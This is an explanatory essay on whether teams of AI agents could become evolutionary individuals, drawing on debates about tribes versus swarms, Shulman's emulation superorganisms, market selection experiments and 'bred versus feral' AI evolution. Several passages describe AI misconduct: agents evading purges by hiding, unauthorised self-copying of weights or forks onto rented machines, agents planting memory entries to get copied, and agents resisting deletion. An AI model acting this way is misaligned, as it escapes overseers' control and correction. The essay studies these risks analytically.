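| Division of tasks | Clear, unassigned and reversible | Not measured | Clear, and partly assigned by other agents |
| Reproductive line | None | None | None |
| Dependence of members | Not measured | None for doing their work | Not measured |

None of the three collectives is an evolutionary individual by Clarke's definition, because in no case do collectives have heritable differences in reproduction. SwarmWorld's society and the July board have the most striking division of labour, but neither reproduces. The pairs come closest to reproducing, but selection acts on their members.

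The lack of evidence about dependence matters most for the July board. METR judges that the board reached milestones that even very long-lived single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached, though it says further experiments are needed to be sure. Even if METR is right, this does not show that any member had become less able to work alone. A few days on a board, without selection, would have been a very short time for that to happen.

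### Tribe or swarm?

Commentators have mostly asked what kind of group the agents formed in July, not whether they were one evolutionary individual. Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that they were a tribe, not a swarm. In a swarm, such as a flock of birds, each member reacts to its neighbours, and the group has no leader or shared script. Members of a tribe imitate their peers, which creates norms. They also admire prestigious members, which encourages sacrifice for the group, and continue past practices, which gives the group lasting institutions. Morris sees norms in the July agents' rules about holds and vetoes, sacrifice in their risky experiments, and lasting institutions in the signatures that let them prove who they were.

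Houston (2026), in *Ant Colonies in the Machine*, prefers the comparison with ants. He writes about a related episode in which OpenAI agents left about 18,000 posts on an old German wiki. No ant understands the whole operation, and the queen does not direct it, but workers leave signals and gather around whatever succeeds. Such a colony can make progress even when most of its agents fail.

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, use "swarm" more broadly. Their "unruly swarms" are populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody could predict by aligning each agent separately. A tribe could be an unruly swarm in this sense, so their view does not compete with Morris's. Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, draws on Marvin Minsky's theory that a mind arises from many small processes, none of which can think.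 The comparison is loose, because each of the July agents could reason at length by itself. It also concerns whether the group thinks as one mind, which it could do without being one evolutionary individual.

METR's record supports both Morris and Houston in places. The agent that looked up a precedent before replacing a missing file was following the ways of the past, and the mailboxes spread by imitation. But when one agent reported an early success in the board's largest project, the share of agents taking part rose from about 20 to over 90 per cent, much as ants converge on food. Errors spread unevenly. Agents quickly rejected one confident forecast of when their machines would next restart, but some believed another wrong forecast and hurried their plans.

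Tribal language is weaker evidence than tribal behaviour. Morris writes that the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community, and many did write about "peers" and "the collective". But language models learn from text by people, who often write about their groups this way. Even if Morris is right, being a tribe does not by itself make the agents one individual.

An experimenter could distinguish between the two readings by giving agents a harmless task and a board they are free to use, then changing one thing at a time.

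| Change | Expected in a swarm | Expected in a tribe |
|---|---|---|
| Post the same request under a respected coordinator's name and under an unknown one | Similar responses | More agents follow the coordinator |
| Stop only the coordinators | Agents keep gathering around what works | Work falters until others take over the role |
| Give new agents a board with an old rule that no longer helps | They soon ignore the rule | They keep it for some time |

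The July record can't replace this experiment. The coordinators stopped at the same time as many ordinary agents, so the fall in activity is consistent with either interpretation. The later agents that took up signing may have been keeping a tradition, but signing also protected them from impersonation, and a swarm would have adopted it for that reason alone.

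## Would competition turn agent collectives into individuals?

Neither the societies in SwarmWorld nor the July message board had to outcompete other groups to survive. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) gave an early argument that such competition would favour tightly unified groups of copies. Shulman's emulations are software that imitates a human brain closely enough to do a person's work, and his superorganisms are groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

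### From cheap copies to superorganisms

Shulman's argument runs as follows:

1. People work much better at some times than at others. An owner could save an emulation's state at its sharpest, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.
2. The owner could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, found the next generation from the best performers and delete the rest.
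3. New copies share the loyalties of the saved state, which the owner can test exhaustively. If every copy consents to deletion after a limited time, none lasts long enough for its values to drift.
4. All these practices delete enormous numbers of copies. Members of a superorganism would accept this, while self-concerned emulations would rather escape.
5. In an unregulated market, owners add copies until wages fall to the cost of running one. Even a modest advantage in productivity then lets one lineage outbid the others for computers.
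6. A country that banned superorganisms might fall far behind one that allowed them. A society of superorganisms might also risk a war that killed 90 per cent of its members, because it could replace them.

To illustrate the fifth step, suppose running an emulation costs $10 a day and a self-concerned emulation earns exactly that. A member of a superorganism earns $12, so its owner can pay up to $12 for the same computer. Once the price rises above $10, the self-concerned emulation can no longer pay to keep running, even though its work is as good as before.

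Shulman thinks some people already hold views that would make them willing members of such a collective. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death. This willingness could also grow down a lineage, because an emulation that cares equally about its two future copies will want them to care about each other, even if it has no such concern for its own siblings.

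### What carries over to present agents

AI agents are just as easy to copy and delete. They don't get tired, but their context windows fill up with old errors and irrelevant logs, so it is useful to restart an agent from a state saved just after it read a client's code. Frequent restarts also limit drift, unless the shared memory preserves it.

The premise about consent mostly doesn't apply, because operators stop agents without asking them. This weakens the argument, because superorganisms win in Shulman's market by accepting deletion when their rivals don't. If every operator can delete every agent, accepting deletion gives no lineage an advantage, so competition can't select for willingness to be deleted. Consent would matter again if some agents could resist deletion.

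Shulman's superorganism also isn't necessarily an evolutionary individual, since he defines it by its members' willingness to sacrifice themselves. It could have a billion members and never produce another superorganism. Its teaching experiments select among its members, much like the repair firm's Friday replacements, and only the market in the fifth step selects between lineages.

### A market that silenced its agents

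Market selection among agents requires neither their consent nor their understanding of the market. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 agents answer arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. The agents all ran on the same model and differed only in their standing instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer. One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, and the other charged them one unit for each token (a fragment of text) they wrote. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, which received a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. In a comparison treatment, they replaced two agents at random each round.

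| Average of ten runs | Wrong answers fined | Tokens charged | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first and last round | 37%, 94% | 37%, 10% | 38%, 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312, 443 | 309, 160 | 310, 383 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of agents in the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The changes under random replacement could be due to chance. In the token market, an agent that wrote 309 tokens a round lost 209 units each time and went bankrupt in its fifth round, while one that wrote 160 lasted until its seventeenth. Some instructions evolved into lines such as "You are a silent calculator". The market did not reward or penalize accuracy, but accuracy collapsed because the model calculates better when it writes out its steps.

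A single founder's descendants took over in eight of the ten token-market runs. This made the agents close kin, but they did not form a collective individual, because they never interacted and each survived or failed on its own.

The effect of competition could depend on whether agents have separate accounts or share one. Suppose an agent in a token market can write a note that takes 200 tokens to write and saves each of its nine teammates 100. If every agent has its own account, the writer loses 200 tokens while the others gain 900 in total, so the market favours agents that read notes but never write them. If the ten share one account and go bankrupt together, the note leaves the team 700 tokens better off, and the market favours teams whose agents write notes. Competition therefore helps to turn teams into individuals only if whole teams fail and successful teams create the ones that replace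 them.

### One template, many discoveries

The economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He doubts that the benefits of shared values outweigh the drawbacks in large groups. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a species do, and a team agrees more than a nation. A group can also coordinate badly even when its members' values are identical. In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, agents with no conflicting aims overwrote each other's answers because they had chosen the same name for their entries.

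Hanson also argues that working from one template limits innovation. If every worker is a short-lived copy of one central emulation, the group loses much of what the copies learn on the job. Copies that stay on different tasks can keep learning, but their minds may be hard to merge afterwards. The copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than that task's specialist.

A shared store partly answers this, because agents can pool what they find without merging. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026. The proof addresses the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem by showing that the equations of fluid motion can break down under smooth external forces. Roughly 10,000 agents worked on it at once, trying different approaches, sharing intermediate findings and building on the promising ones. They reached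 the proof in about 88 hours and spent another 17 making it checkable by computer. An agent can use another's intermediate result without sharing the experience that led to it.

Mathematics suits this method unusually well because mathematicians can write a result down in full. In other work, more of what an agent has learned stays in its context window and is missing from its notes. The repair firm could measure how much is missing by giving the same jobs to a specialist in payment code, a fresh agent with the specialist's notes, and a fresh agent without them. If they scored 90, 84 and 70, the notes would account for 14 points of the specialist's 20-point advantage, and Hanson's objection would apply to the other six.

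Pooling has a cost of its own, because it can make all the agents do the same thing. A model by Lo and Zhao shows why that is dangerous. Each member of a lineage chooses action *a* or action *b*. In each generation only one action works, and it is the same one for everybody. Members that chose it leave *m* offspring each, and the rest leave none. If *a* works with probability *p* and a share *f* of the members choose it, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

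log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* = *p*. The table takes *m* = 2 and *p* = 0.7.

| Share of members choosing *a* | Typical growth per generation |
|---|---|
| 50% | None |
| 70% | 8.6% |
| 90% | −6.9% |
| 100% | Extinction the first time *b* is right |

A lineage that always chooses *a* has only a 3 per cent chance of surviving ten generations, although *a* is usually the better choice.

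All members of a lineage in this model inherit the same tendency, and variety comes from chance in how each one acts, so a single template is not fatal by itself. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so forks of one saved state can also act differently. But a live store that recommends *a* to every agent pushes the team towards the bottom row of the table. The firm could avoid this by keeping several teams with separate stores.

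Competition between teams may matter little when agents can learn. Lo and Zhao compare adaptation by selection alone, adaptation by inherited learning, and adaptation by agents that also generate and test variants of themselves. When learning is effective enough, selection alone is the slowest and testing variants is the fastest. If a losing team can read how the winner works, the winner's methods can spread without the losing team dying out. Selection is still important when agents test their variants against a faulty measure of success, because more testing then only leads them to the wrong behaviour faster. Selection on real outcomes, such as clients leaving, can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

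### Contracts instead of loyalty

Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade can secure most of the gains Shulman describes. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer pay for itself. Shulman had argued that a superorganism could protect its improved workers from piracy without the law, because its members would refrain from copying themselves too much. Hanson replies that emulations would need property rights to protect them from copies of other people anyway, and that it would cost little to apply the same rules among copies of the same person.

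If he is right, competition would produce an economy of separate traders, each with its own earnings and descendants. Such an economy would be a poor candidate for an evolutionary individual, however well the traders cooperated.

Present agents have no property to trade. The firm owns the computers and collects the fees, so it doesn't need the agents to be loyal or to agree to a contract. Trade would also work badly within a live memory store. If an agent had to pay a dollar to read a note, it would skip any note it expected to be worth less, even though reading it would take nothing from the writer. It makes sense for rival firms to charge each other for notes, because useful notes can win clients for whoever has them. So we might expect agents to share notes freely inside teams and firms to trade them under contract. This would keep the stores separate, but it wouldn't make any team reproduce.

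Hanson concedes that workers who do a similar range of tasks would probably be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and that this would help them coordinate a little, but he sees no reason for it to lead to much more coordination on larger scales. Much of his disagreement with Shulman is therefore about how large coordinated groups would be. That matters less here, because a team of ten could be an evolutionary individual just as a team of ten million could.

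### Bred or feral

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a related argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They warn that even very simple self-copying programs have evolved cheating and parasitism in ecosystem conditions.

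They don't think breeding is safe either. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers bred animals for traits that did not affect human control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system escape control. Imperfect control also selects for whatever evades it. Suppose one agent in 1,000 is good at hiding, and each purge deletes 99 per cent of ordinary agents but only 90 per cent of the hiders. If the survivors multiply back to the original number after each purge, hiders make up 1 per cent of agents after the first, 9 per cent after the second and half after the third.

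The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in *PNAS* with a commentary called "Domesticated, not feral", and at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. He agrees that evolution without human control would be dangerous, as he and Simon Friederich had written earlier in *The Selfish Machine*, but he denies that such evolution is close. Müller and colleagues point out that companies, hobbyists and users all select among AI systems. Boudry considers this selection by many breeders, as with dogs, rather than blind selection. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding system that Müller and colleagues see as a step towards an ecosystem, selects agents by tests that people chose. Boudry adds that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder to control.

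Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that people have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, so breeders can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also note that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation, and that such copying could turn breeding into an ecosystem. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that dog breeders judged dogs by outward traits for millennia without understanding genes.

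The simulated market partly supports both sides. People set its prices, and the agents became inaccurate even though no price rewarded inaccuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues chose the task to demonstrate this kind of side effect, but a firm that only wanted to save tokens could cause it accidentally. Breeding can therefore go wrong, as Müller and colleagues fear. But the failure was easy to see, and customers who checked the answers would have selected against it, as Boudry would expect.

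### Models, agents or teams

Whether AI escapes human control is a separate question from whether teams of agents become individuals. Müller and colleagues use the broad notion of a major transition, and Szathmáry describes the feared outcome as one in which evolvable AI replaces or at least dominates humans. A population of separate agents could do that without any team becoming an individual. Boudry could also be right that people remain in control even if teams become individuals, because a breeder can select whole teams. Experimenters did the equivalent with bacteria when they bred mats of *Pseudomonas*.

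| What reproduces | People choose | Nobody chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Models | A developer builds the next version from the one that tests best | A model copies its weights to other machines |
| Single agents | The repair firm forks its best coder | An agent starts forks of itself on rented computers |
| Whole teams | The firm copies its most profitable team and its store | A team sets up another team with a copy of its store |

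Only the bottom row can produce individuals made of many agents. The bottom left is the easier place to start because a breeder can keep teams apart and make them reproduce. In the bottom right, teams would have to do both themselves. An open memory store would attract agents that read without contributing, or that plant entries to get themselves copied. If a bred team went feral before it could control its own membership, it might well break up into competing agents.

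Selection among models can also look like selection among teams. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who observed that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", and not on whole systems that have to survive. If a developer trains its next model on the records of successful teams, all teams will get better at teamwork at once, though none will have descended from another, and they may even become more alike.

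Drexler also describes systems that start dozens of models for brief tasks, with no lasting unified entity. That description fits many short-lived helpers, but it fits a team less well if the team's shared memory lasts for months and passes to new teams. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators assess the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve. That would suit teams better than assessing the weights alone, which would miss heritable differences in the shared memory.

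### People as parts

Paul Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg suggest that the new individual might include people. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, says that humans could provide reproduction and energy while AI serves as the "informational hub". It mentions two early signs of this: AI's influence on people's careers and choice of partners, and people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions.

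Rainey had earlier explained how such a pair could be inherited together. A law might require every child to receive a device loaded with the contents of a parent's AI. People whose AI helped them have more children would then pass on both their genes and the AI. As with mitochondria, inheriting the AI from only one parent should limit conflict. Rainey thinks whole human societies are far less likely to become individuals, because they don't found offspring societies as beehives do, and their members would have strong reasons to break any burdensome rule that held a group together.

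The human and the AI in a human–AI pair would reproduce at very different speeds. A human generation lasts about 25 years. In that time, a firm that copied its AI teams every quarter would produce 100 generations of teams. If the AI in the pair evolved that fast, selection could change it many times before the human had a child.

A firm with its agents avoids this mismatch because it can open a new branch within months and hire people who are already adults. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* predicts that competition would lead such firms to train or keep people according to how closely they followed the AI's routines. People might end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, even though humans made the AI.

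The repair firm could test whether its people belong inside the individual by opening two branches, A and B, and then swapping their agents, along with the agents' stores. The scores below are invented.

| Branch's score | If the agents matter most | If the pairing matters most |
|---|---|---|
| A's agents with A's staff | 80 | 80 |
| A's agents with B's staff | 78 | 60 |
| B's agents with A's staff | 60 | 58 |
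| B's agents with B's staff | 58 | 78 |

In the middle column, changing the agents makes a difference of 20 points and changing the staff only two, so the agents and their store are the better candidate for the evolutionary individual, and the staff are part of their environment. Every team also needs a legal owner to sign contracts and rent computers, but since this need is the same for all teams, it doesn't affect the conclusion. In the last column, the two sets of agents differ by only two points on average and the two staffs not at all, but each branch does about 20 points better with its own combination of agents and staff, an advantage that would be lost if only the agents were copied.

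The firm together with its agents is the better candidate in that case, provided that new branches can inherit the combination. Nobody can copy the staff, but experienced people could move to each new branch, or its agents could train recruits in the parent branch's ways. If new branches resembled their parents more than they resembled other branches, and better combinations founded more branches, selection could act on people and agents together. If every branch had to find a good combination by luck, selection could not accumulate improvements. Unlike mitochondria, employees can also leave for a rival and take their half of the combination with them.
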